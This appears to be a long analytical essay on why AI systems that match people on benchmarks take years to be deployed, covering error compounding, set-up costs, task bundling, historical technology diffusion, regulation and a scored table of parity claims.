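People using AI often can't tell easy items from hard ones as readily as they can tell neat forms from smudged ones. A system may answer one question correctly and get a similar one wrong. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans studies how this affects adoption. In his model, tasks lie along a line, and the system has the right answers only at scattered points. It estimates the answers in between, so its errors are larger where the gaps are wider.

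Gans compares the system to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the distance walked. Weighted by that distance, the average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A benchmark that takes one question from each gap corresponds to the plain average, while users' experience corresponds to the weighted average because more of their tasks fall in the wide gaps.

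If the known points are scattered at random, the average squared error users encounter is exactly twice the benchmark's. More generally, the ratio is 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the widths of the gaps between known points divided by their mean. A larger model has more known points and smaller gaps, but the ratio stays at two as long as the points remain random. A forecaster who relies on the benchmark will therefore, in Gans's words, "predict adoption too early". If errors fall by a fifth each year, as in the form example, they take 3.1 years to halve, so the forecast could be early by roughly that long.

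A firm that trusted the benchmark would start using a system before its benefits outweighed its errors. The model also predicts that users who know the true average accuracy but cannot tell which answers are reliable will reject a system whose errors outweigh its benefits on average, even if it would be useful for many of their tasks. If they could identify those tasks, they could use the system only for them. Better warnings about doubtful answers could therefore shorten the lag without any improvement in accuracy.

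The factor of two comes from the model's assumptions. The two averages would be equal if the points were evenly spaced, or if the benchmark sampled tasks as often as users meet them. A later version of the work, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), drops the fixed direction and concludes that losses in use exceed those on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst. Gans recommends that providers publish scores by type of task, so that each organisation can weight them by its own mix of tasks. In the form example, separate error rates for neat and smudged forms would have let the firm calculate the 12% before buying anything.

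### Errors over long tasks

A small error rate per step can become a large one over a whole task. If a system gets each of n steps right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time.

Compounding affects people too, so a person with the same p would have the same chance of success, but it magnifies small differences in p. A person who gets 99.5% of steps right would complete 61% of the 100-step tasks, 24 percentage points more than the machine. A benchmark of single steps would need thousands of items to detect that half-point difference per step, so a system could appear to match people on the benchmark and still fail far more often on real projects.

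The formula also means that progress can look slow on short tests while it is fast on long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the number of steps a system can complete with success rate s is about ln(s)/ln(p). For a success rate of 50%, that is 69 steps if p is 99% and 693 if p is 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point on a single-step benchmark would therefore let the system complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

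This calculation assumes that a system never corrects a mistake and that its accuracy stays constant. Sinha and colleagues tested the second assumption with a task that needed no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and the models had to look up one word at a time and keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but among those that answered without first reasoning in text, even the best fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 steps. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier steps, the models made more mistakes later. Larger models had the same problem, so pⁿ overestimates their success if p is their accuracy on the first step.

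Models that reason before answering did not make more mistakes after earlier ones. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in one go. But a longer task can still make reasoning models less accurate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two such models the same opening steps in shorter and longer versions of a task. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the shared steps in the version with twice as many steps. The longer lists of data in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. A score on short tasks may therefore overstate accuracy even on the first few steps of a long one.

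### How much longer 99% reliability takes

METR summarises an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the agent should complete at a given success rate (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The usual rate is 50%, which is too low for most unsupervised work. Horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which had too little data to measure horizons at very high rates, such as 95%.

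The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. The 99% horizon would be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, or roughly six doublings behind it. METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months, so a customer who needed 99% reliability would have to wait about four years longer than one who accepted 50%. If the doubling time were four months, the extra wait would be about two years.

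In February 2026, Ord dropped his assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had found that success fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant rate implied, and Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Two curves fitted METR's data about equally well, but one gave a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the other's. If horizons double every seven months, that difference amounts to two and a half years of progress, so the wait for high reliability is very uncertain even for a forecaster who knows the 50% horizon exactly.

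Zhao showed that the curves also cannot establish how the failure rate changes within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Agents would complete 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks, more than the 49% that a single constant rate would give. The failure rate is constant within every task, but it seems to fall because the longer tasks that agents complete are more likely to be easy ones.

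Ord also observed that people's success in METR's data fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. They completed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half and more than 20% of those lasting 12 hours, compared with the 6% or so that a constant rate would have given. People may be better than AI at catching their own mistakes, or the figures may mix people of different abilities. If people do recover better, AI would match them on short tasks well before long ones. On the Remote Labor Index, however, projects that took people longer were not harder for AI agents.

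### Set-up cost and vision tasks

Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a computer vision system would be exactly as accurate as the worker it replaced, so a firm's decision to use it depended only on cost. They identified 420 visual tasks in US job descriptions, such as checking products for damage, and surveyed people who knew the jobs about the accuracy each task required. They then compared the cost of a system over five years with the pay of the workers who did the task.

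Only 23% of the pay for these visual tasks went to work that was worth automating. The main obstacle was the set-up cost, which the study estimated at $1,765,000 for engineering plus $242,840 a year for maintenance. The total over five years is about $3 million, excluding data and computing. At the $0.98 saved per form in the earlier example, a firm would need to process about 3 million forms to recover that amount.

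Few firms have that much visual work. A bakery with five bakers might save $14,000 a year if a camera checked the ingredients, far less than maintenance alone would cost. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. These estimates used prices from 2022 and 2023, seven or eight years after the ImageNet parity claim, so set-up cost alone can produce a long lag.

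| Assumption | Share of pay for visual tasks worth automating |
|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system | 23% |
| The same, with free data and computing and little engineering | 49% |
| One system for each task serves the whole country | 88% |

The first and last rows differ because of N, the number of items that share the set-up cost. If thousands of bakeries used one system, the cost for each would be small. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would happen quickly, because someone has to persuade all those firms to buy the system, and it may not suit every firm.

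The engineering cost is the study's weakest number because it comes from a single non-vision project and the model applies it to every task. Still, changing any one cost assumption within a reasonable range never raised the share above 33%. About 40% of the tasks also required higher accuracy than any in the data behind the cost estimates.

The larger uncertainty is whether firms still need a custom system. General models can now answer questions about pictures without extra training, and using one would bring a task closer to the second or third row. Svanberg and colleagues expected this to work only for some tasks. They described a manufacturer that wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs, which no general model was likely to have seen.

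Li and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later estimated that about 11% of pay for visual tasks was worth automating for individual firms, mostly through partial automation. In their model, firms choose how accurate a system to build, so the lower figure does not mean automation became less attractive after 2024.

As AI systems get cheaper, more tasks become worth automating, but slowly. In Svanberg and colleagues' simulation, if total costs had halved every year from 2022, tasks accounting for half of the pay for visual work would have been worth automating by 2026. If costs fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, members of the same team therefore expect automation to happen in two phases, starting with tasks that are already worth automating and continuing more slowly with those that require cheaper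 AI or new business models.

### The falling price of a given score

The cost of running language models has fallen much faster than that. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked, from April 2024 to late 2025, the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. It fell about five- to tenfold a year. On the science test GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The programming data were too sparse to establish that the cost fell at all. An earlier study estimated that prices fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, but it measured the price per token, the unit of text that providers charge for. Gundlach and colleagues counted the whole cost of the test, which includes the much longer answers of reasoning models.

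These price falls can quickly remove running cost as an obstacle. Suppose a machine has reached true parity but costs $5 per form, five times as much as a clerk. If its price falls fivefold each year, it will cost the same as the clerk after one year. At the slowest rate that Gundlach and colleagues measured, this would take about three years.

Cheaper models make little difference where running costs are already low. In the form example with $20 errors, cutting the software's running cost from $0.02 to $0.002 would shorten the lag by only about two weeks, because mistakes account for nearly all of its total cost. A lower price per answer also doesn't reduce the cost of engineers or of labelling a firm's own data, so F can remain high while m falls.

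Firms that need the best available accuracy may not see lower bills. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a whole benchmark had stayed level or risen, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. A task that only the newest models can do is therefore likely to be expensive at first. Its price should then fall quickly if the firm still accepts the same accuracy a year later.

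## How workplaces, regulators and distribution change the lag

An AI system that is cheap and accurate may still go unused for years because it does only one of the many tasks in a job, or because the firm, its regulator or its insurer has to change something first. Distribution can shorten or lengthen the lag. A search company can give a new ability to a billion people in a few months, while a company that sells to hospitals has to persuade them one at a time.

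### Jobs made of many tasks

Benchmarks usually test one task, but employers pay people to do whole jobs. If a task takes up a share s of a worker's time and AI makes it k times as fast, the time needed for the job falls to

1 − s + s/k

Radiologists in the 2012 study spent 36% of their time interpreting images. Software that read every image instantly, with nobody checking it, would free all of that time, and software that doubled their reading speed would free half of it, or 18% of their total time. With instant reading, a department of ten radiologists could do the same work with seven, but a clinic with only one would still need that person.

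This sum treats tasks as independent. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) instead multiply the qualities of a worker's tasks, so one badly done task spoils the whole output. (The name comes from the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger.) When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better.

Suppose a worker divides the day equally among four tasks, the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it, and the value of the day's output, initially $100, is proportional to the product of the four qualities. If a machine at parity takes over one task, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three, and the output is worth 100 × (4/3)³, or $237. If it takes over two, the worker has twice as long for each of the other two, and the output is worth $400. If the machine costs $145 per task per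 day, automating one task leaves the firm with $92, less than the original $100, but automating two leaves it with $110. The firm will therefore automate both tasks or neither, so parity on one may not lead to deployment until a machine also reaches parity on the other.

The example exaggerates the gains, since few tasks improve in proportion to the time people spend on them. But Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate tasks in bundles, even when the technology improves smoothly. Partial automation can raise workers' income because it makes their remaining tasks more valuable. In that case, forecasts that add up the tasks AI could do will predict too many job losses.

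The order of the tasks also affects how much time AI saves, according to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026). For example, an hour-long process might have ten equal steps, five of which AI can do almost instantly. Each time a person hands work to the AI, instructing it and checking the result takes four minutes. If the five steps follow one another, they need only one handover, and using AI saves 26 minutes. If they alternate with human steps, they need five handovers, and using AI saves only ten minutes.

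A large randomised trial suggests that work involving several people is especially slow to change. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 6,000 office workers in several industries for six months. Half received an AI tool inside the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. Those offered the tool spent 1.4 fewer hours a week on email, about 3.5% of a 40-hour week, and seemed to finish documents somewhat faster. Their time in meetings did not change significantly. Workers can change how they answer email on their own, but shortening a meeting requires other people's agreement. The trial took place during the tool's first year, so it can't show whether teams changed their habits later.

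Firms can also change how they divide tasks among jobs. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that a firm may keep a senior job intact while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. The number of senior professionals could then stay level while AI replaced their assistants, so a forecaster who counted only the professionals would miss the substitution.

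### Electric motors and factory layouts

In 1990 the economist Paul David compared computers with electric motors to explain why a new technology can spread for years without making firms much more productive. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* gives some of his figures. Around 1900, two decades after the light bulb was invented, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power.

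| Date | Electricity's share of factory power |
|---|---|
| 1884 | First use in a factory |
| About 1900 | Less than 5% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

The first date comes from Devine (1983), and the last two shares come from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners first used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafts, an arrangement called group drive. This let them keep their buildings and machines, but it also kept the old layout in place.

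The larger gains came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through the plant faster and with less backtracking. Factories could have one storey and lighter walls, because the walls no longer had to support shafts. Workers could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked and were unprofitable to replace. Electricity from regional utilities also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914–1917. Manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the capital and labour that produced it over the three decades before the change, and more than 5% a year faster from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

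Rising wages, as well as electric motors, probably led employers to organise labour better. By the early 1920s, after war and new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier.

Electricity took about 35 years to go from its first factory use to supplying half of factory power, but it was expensive for most of that time. Those years resemble the wait for AI to match humans more than the lag afterward. Once prices fell, electricity took only 12 to 15 years to reach an 80% share of factory power in 1929. AI might spread even faster because it doesn't require a new building. However, many firms have old computer systems that still work, so they have the same reason to put off replacing them as factory owners had with their old equipment.

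### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, give a general account of this delay. A firm that adopts a technology such as AI also has to redesign its processes, train its staff and adapt its software. Economists usually measure productivity growth as whatever output growth the measured inputs do not explain:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

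Suppose a firm with 100 workers assigns ten of them to reorganise its work around AI. Its output falls by a tenth while its workforce stays the same, so measured productivity falls, even though the ten are building something valuable. Two years later they return to their usual work, and the new processes raise output to 20% above its original level. Measured productivity then rises too much, because nobody counted the reorganisation as an investment. On a graph, the measurement error dips and then rises, like the letter J.

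Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated these hidden investments from share prices. If investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets, part of the difference may represent trained staff and better processes. Adjusting for these investments put US productivity 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Software had the clearest effect, and the effect of AI was still small. High share prices can also reflect market power or optimism, so the estimates may be too large.

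The J-curve is mainly a theory of measurement, but it also suggests why firms can't eliminate the lag by spending more. In the model, firms that invest faster give up disproportionately more output, so copying a competitor's systems overnight is far more expensive than copying them gradually. In the deployment rule, reorganisation is part of the set-up cost F, which remains even if the AI model is free. The J-curve also implies that productivity figures are a poor guide to when deployment began, because measured productivity may fall when firms start to use AI seriously.

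### Approval, liability and payment

In the form-reading example, the firm kept a human reviewer until checking cost more than it saved. If the law required a person to sign every form, the firm would have to keep the reviewer no matter how accurate the software became, and the lag before software replaced the reviewer would depend on when the law changed. US regulators lifted this kind of restriction for one narrow task when they cleared eye-screening software that works without a clinician.

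Liability can have a similar effect without a ban. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that doctors who rely on a bad diagnosis from a chatbot face malpractice claims and professional discipline. In an American Medical Association survey they cite, most doctors used AI for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes, but only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Doctors may also have doubted the chatbots' diagnoses, so the survey can't isolate the effect of liability.

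Payment rules affect how much a product is used, even when it is legal and accurate. Comparing Medicare's mammogram payment with the billing code for eye screening suggests that a payment works best when it rewards a small change to work the clinic already does.

Some of the delay is useful because it leaves time for testing. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis, so some of its apparent accuracy in testing came from what doctors already knew. Independent tests before the launch might have revealed the problem.

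Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. The researchers attribute this largely to safety, since complex models are harder to check. Firms may also have had no reason to switch, if complex models predict such behaviour little better than simple ones. New rules can follow deployment. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part, regulators added circuit breakers that pause trading.

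### Updates and purchases

A company that already has users can deploy a new AI ability by changing its product. Google's AI Overviews spread quickly because people only had to keep searching as before. A firm that buys AI usually has to connect it to its records, check its security and test it. Some tests, such as McDonald's trial of automated ordering, end without a purchase.

Trials also limit how fast a supplier can grow, while an update to a search engine has no such limit. If a supplier has staff for 20 trials at a time, each trial takes six months and half of them lead to a sale, it will gain 20 customers a year, however good its software is.

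But people may not use a new capability even when they have access to it. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day, according to AI as Normal Technology. Their use rose dramatically after August 2025, when GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to reason. Most users had apparently not known about the option or not bothered to select it, so the lag before routine use depended on a default setting as well as on access.

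### Adoption lags of older technologies

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach up to 166 countries. The mean lag from invention to a country's adoption was 47 years and the median was 35. They put the mean at 45 years in the version published in 2010. The lag was 4.3 years shorter on average for technologies invented ten years later.

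Adoption here means the start of a technology's use in a country, which the researchers inferred from the shape of its later growth. For example, they estimated that the United States adopted steamships in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. Most people or firms would start using a technology later, so these figures are closer to the lag before a first product than the lag before routine use. The lags are also measured from invention, which often comes long before a technology is competitive.

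Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), extended the method to 31 technologies and found a mean lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention | Mean lag to adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
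| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

The lags are shrinking, but more slowly than the table suggests. Data that end in 2023 cannot show a 40-year lag for a technology invented in 2009. Fink and colleagues also selected technologies that had already spread widely, so recent inventions that are spreading slowly are missing. The 4G figures measure how many people a network covers rather than how many use it.

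Some of the decline must be real, because Comin and Hobijn found almost the same trend before 1950, when this bias was much weaker. Fink and colleagues estimate that in rich countries the lag falls by 0.68% for each later year of invention, so it halves in about a century. It is well established that first users now wait less, but not that routine use also comes sooner. Fink and colleagues' data can't show whether rich countries reach full use sooner, because the data measure how intensively each country uses a technology relative to the rich countries' own average.

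### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They divide the process into four stages: inventing methods, building products, early adoption by individuals and firms, and wider changes in organisations, laws and habits. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, and a breakthrough in methods does not remove the limits on the later stages.

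Product development can be slow because some lessons come only from real use. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars have taken more than two decades because each round of learning has to be safe enough for public roads. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each workplace. Adoption then depends on how fast people can change their own routines, and the last stage depends on how fast they can agree to change the routines they share.

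The argument does not assume that AI will stop improving. In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor write that a disappointing model should not make people more sympathetic to their view, and a breakthrough should not make them less sympathetic. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the "AI 2027" scenario, considers it crucial whether AI will be able to improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, but they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself.

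Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces part of the disagreement to whether highly capable AI can be developed in an "ivory tower", without experience in real workplaces. If it can, it might already be able to learn a workplace's routines when it is first deployed there. If it first needs years of workplace experience, its development can't get far ahead of its deployment.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that gradual early effects would not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. After about 16 years, electric motors still accounted for less than 5% of factory power, but they passed 50% in the next two decades. Slow early use of AI is therefore weak evidence that use will stay slow.

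Critics can also reply that a general model needs little adaptation for each new task. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for some products, such as translation apps, which language models have made almost trivial to build. The lag to a first product has nearly disappeared for such software because companies can add a new model on the day it launches. Using the model for a particular firm's work still takes effort, as Epoch AI found when it tried models on its own tasks.

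Agents might do some of this integration work. Their results in the Ruby on Rails test suggest they can write much of the code that connects a new system to old ones. If agents cut the engineering cost of Svanberg and colleagues' custom vision system by 90%, its total five-year cost would fall from about $3 million to $1.4 million, and further if they also took over maintenance.

Other parts of integration have remained human work. AI as Normal Technology reports that in 2025 OpenAI was sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and working directly with farmers on recommendations for pesticide use. This suggests that customers could not yet leave the whole job to agents, though agents have improved greatly since. People also still have to review the code agents write, as the Faros AI data showed.

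The argument from fast uptake is strong for routine use. About 40% of US adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer cost far more than a chatbot and that many people used AI only occasionally, with AI use accounting for 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours in August 2024. That share reached 5.7% a year later, so use was becoming more intensive as well as more widespread, but from a low base.

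Danish evidence shows that workplaces can adopt chatbots widely with little initial effect on employment. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys about AI use to official employment records. Most employers in the occupations best suited to chatbots had introduced them in some form, and workers reported benefits. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out effects larger than 2% on earnings or working hours. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated the average time saved at 3%.

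Employers did reorganise tasks. According to RFBerlin's summary of the study, one in five users in supportive workplaces took on new work, such as reviewing AI output or fitting AI into existing processes. This looks like the start of the reorganisation that the J-curve describes, but it could also mean that AI creates nearly as much work as it saves.

The Danish results are a limited test of substitution. They compare people and workplaces that adopted chatbots with those that did not, so they could miss a change that affected both groups equally. They also stop in late 2024, before coding agents could reliably do whole tasks. The more recent fall in call centre employment suggests that some substitution has begun in that industry, though much more slowly than people took up chatbots.

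## Whether parity milestones predict deployment

A leading indicator has to change before the thing it forecasts. It should also give few false alarms, miss few events, and precede them by about the same interval each time. Building permits do well on all four counts. Builders need a permit before they start a house, they use most of the permits they get, and work usually begins within a few months.

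The same test applies to parity claims. One possible rule is that routine use follows a parity claim within five years. The rule's precision is the share of claims for which this happens, and its recall is the share of deployments that a claim preceded.

### Nine parity claims and what followed

| Parity claim | First product | Routine use | Substitution | Routine use within five years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
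| Faces, 2014 | −7 years | About 8 years (all US international airports) | One task at border gates | No |
| Photographs, February 2015 | −1.7 years | 5 years or slightly more (a fifth of people online) | No single lag | Borderline |
| Conversational speech, October 2016 | −6.9 years | About 8 years (a fifth of US doctors) | More than 10 years | No |
| Diabetic eye disease, November 2016 | −5 to −6 years | More than 7 years (US) | Part of the grading | No |
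| Pneumonia on X-rays, November 2017 | At most 5 years | About 7 years (half of radiologists use some AI) | More than 9 years | No |
| Reading comprehension, January 2018 | −4 years | 7.5 years (a third of people online) | No single lag | No |
| Translation, March 2018 | −20.3 years | −2 years (a seventh of people online) | More than 8.7 years | Before parity |
| Programming contests, February 2022 | −0.6 years | 2.3 years (62% of surveyed programmers) | More than 4.8 years | Yes |
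| US bar exam, March 2023 | −0.3 years | 1.7 years (23% of US workers) | More than 3.7 years | Yes |

The bar exam stands for all the later claims about language models in professional work, whose lags end at the same two events.

Parity milestones do not help forecast first products. In eight of the nine cases, a company or public agency was already using or offering the ability before AI reached parity. The ninth, chest X-rays, may fit the same pattern, since earlier tools could have been on sale before the European approval of 2022. Parity usually came before substitution, but no case has gone far enough to show how long the lag is. The five-year rule can therefore be tested only on routine use.

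### Lip reading

In November 2016, a month after Microsoft's speech claim, two papers reported that software had beaten people at lip reading. LipNet, a system from the University of Oxford, got 95.2% of words right on silent videos, and 88.6% when the speakers were new to it. Three hearing-impaired students got 52.3%. Every sentence followed the same pattern as "place blue at F nine now", with four to 25 choices for each word, so only 64,000 sentences were possible.

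The other paper, *Lip Reading Sentences in the Wild*, used BBC television programmes, where people can say anything. Its software had a word error rate of about 50%, compared with 74% for a professional lip reader, even leaving out the clips the professional declined to attempt.

Ten years later, lip-reading software is still not in routine use. The Belfast company Liopa tested an app in British hospitals for patients who could not speak, but it recognised only a list of set phrases. The parity claims were correct in a narrow sense, but people are so bad at lip reading that software could match them and still get half the words wrong, which makes a transcript of little use. Most customers who want a transcript also have the sound, so they can transcribe that instead.

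### The five-year rule's score

Including lip reading, there are ten parity claims. Translation was already in routine use before its claim, so the rule had nothing to predict. Of the other nine, the rule was right about two, wrong about six and borderline on one, photographs.

Looser definitions would improve the rule's score. If voice search counts as speech recognition, routine use came before parity and that case drops out. If Google's use of BERT for almost every English query by October 2020 counts as routine use of reading comprehension, the lag was 2.8 years. If photographs also count as a success, the rule would be right in four of eight cases. A ten-year rule would be right in seven of nine cases under the original definitions, but its forecast is too vague for most firms to plan around.

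The lag also varies. Across the ten claims, the median time to routine use is about seven years if abilities not yet in routine use are counted for as long as they have been observed, and six years if they are left out. A quarter of abilities reached routine use within 2.3 years of the claim and three quarters within eight. For a parity claim published in December 2026, the middle half of these lags would put routine use between early 2029 and the end of 2034.

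None of these numbers is very reliable. Even if the nine cases were a random sample, two successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 60%. The sample also isn't random, because these are famous claims, which probably attracted more investment than obscure ones, and obscure claims that led nowhere are easy to overlook. The threshold for routine use also varies from a seventh of users to well over half, depending on which figures companies and surveys published.

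Both successes involve language models and date from 2022 or later. The older cases may no longer apply if general models reach users faster than software built for one task, but two cases that share a technology are not enough to establish this. Their lags are also short partly because parity was claimed only after people could already use both products.

### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis show the opposite failure, in which deployment came without a parity result on a benchmark. In October 2020, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a taxi service with nobody at the wheel to the public in Phoenix. Its software had not matched a human driver on any standard driving test.

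The closest thing to a parity claim came in December 2023, when Waymo researchers reported crash rates from 7.1 million driverless miles. The cars had 0.41 crashes with reported injuries per million miles, compared with an estimated 2.78 for human drivers in the same areas. If this counts as parity, the first product came about three years before it. The product could hardly have come afterward, because serious crashes are so rare that Waymo had to run the service for years to collect the evidence.

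In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. Baidu, its largest Chinese competitor, had reported 250,000 a week in October 2025. Both are real businesses but still small. Uber averaged about 38 million trips a day in the third quarter of 2025, including deliveries, so Waymo's weekly total was less than 0.2% of Uber's.

Robotaxis have also reached the stages in an unusual order. Each ride replaces a paid driver, so robotaxis have begun to substitute for workers on a small scale while routine use is still distant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which surveyed forecasters expected cultural resistance, infrastructure and regulation to still limit deployment in 2030.

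### The Safety Report's estimates

Survey data support Bengio and colleagues' estimate that coding assistants became common within one to four years of release. The share of surveyed programmers using AI tools reached 44% about two years after Copilot's preview came out in June 2021, and 62% after 2.9 years.

The source cited for it is much weaker. Liang, Yang and Myers (2023), in *A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants*, studied what made the tools easy or hard to use. They emailed 10,530 people who had followed or copied the online projects of Copilot and a competitor, Tabnine, and 410 replied. Most of them used the tools, including 306 who used Copilot. A sample chosen for its interest in coding assistants cannot show how many programmers in general had adopted them. The survey also took place in January 2023, 19 months after Copilot's preview, which was too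 early to observe what happened in its third or fourth year.

Their estimate that health AI often takes three to five years to go from parity to wide use looks too short for the two diagnostic cases in the table, where the lags are about seven years and more than seven. Two cases can't refute a claim about what often happens. But the estimate does match earlier steps in the history of eye screening, which US standards of care supported after about three years and doctors could bill for after four. The estimate may therefore describe the time until a health system is ready to use a product, rather than the time until the product is widely used.

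Its cited source is a 2022 Brookings article by the economists Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis on why health care was slow to adopt AI. The eye and X-ray claims were then only about five and four years old, and neither ability was in routine use. An average lag calculated from completed cases at that time would have left both out, and omitting unfinished cases makes typical lags look too short.

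### Do high scores lead to use?

A parity claim could still help predict deployment if buyers responded to benchmark scores. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in research, product development and policy who had used benchmarks or decided against using them. Low scores could prevent deployment, but high scores did not guarantee it. Product teams often built their own tests because public ones did not resemble their work.

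The interviewees used scores mainly to compare one model with another. A firm may well buy the best available model even if it scores below people, so the human score that defines parity need not enter the decision. The interviewees' use of scores is therefore compatible with the many products that launched before parity.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* gives three reasons why good scores failed to carry over in its 28 deployments. Some benchmarks measured a convenient substitute for what mattered, such as whether code ran rather than whether it was secure, and about 40% of one assistant's solutions had security flaws. Others measured performance at one moment, so they missed students who did better with AI but learned less. Averages also hid poor performance for some groups, such as Black speakers using speech recognition. A parity claim can be true despite any of these problems, so a forecaster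 who knows only the headline score cannot tell which deployments they will affect.

Songül Tolan and colleagues linked 328 benchmarks to 14 mental abilities, such as planning and visual processing, and those abilities to 59 kinds of work task. They used these links to estimate which occupations AI might affect, including ones for which nobody had built a product. But they measured how much research each benchmark attracted, not how well systems scored, so the results reflect where researchers were working.

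A 2019 study by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans directly tested whether rising benchmark scores predicted job losses. It found that US occupations more affected by benchmark progress had slightly higher wage growth and no change in employment. The study covers a period before modern language models.

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026) compared what language models could do with what people used them for. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up tasks making up 94% of the work, while observed use of Anthropic's model Claude covered 33%. The theoretical figure comes from ratings of whether a model could at least halve the time a task takes, which is a lower standard than parity. The observed figure leaves out other companies' models and so understates total use. Even allowing generously for that, a forecaster who assumed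 people were using AI for every feasible task would have greatly overestimated deployment.

### Benchmarks that last only months

The date of a parity claim also depends on when the benchmark was published, and this matters more as benchmarks stop being informative sooner. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reports that this took several years for ImageNet and Switchboard, but only about one year for SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE. The time to the first parity claim has declined similarly.

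| Benchmark | Released | First parity claim | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard test calls | 2000 | October 2016 | About 16 years |
| ImageNet contest | 2010 | February 2015 | About 5 years |
| SQuAD | June 2016 | January 2018 | 1.6 years |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | January 2021 | 1.7 years |
| MMLU | September 2020 | December 2023 | 3.3 years |
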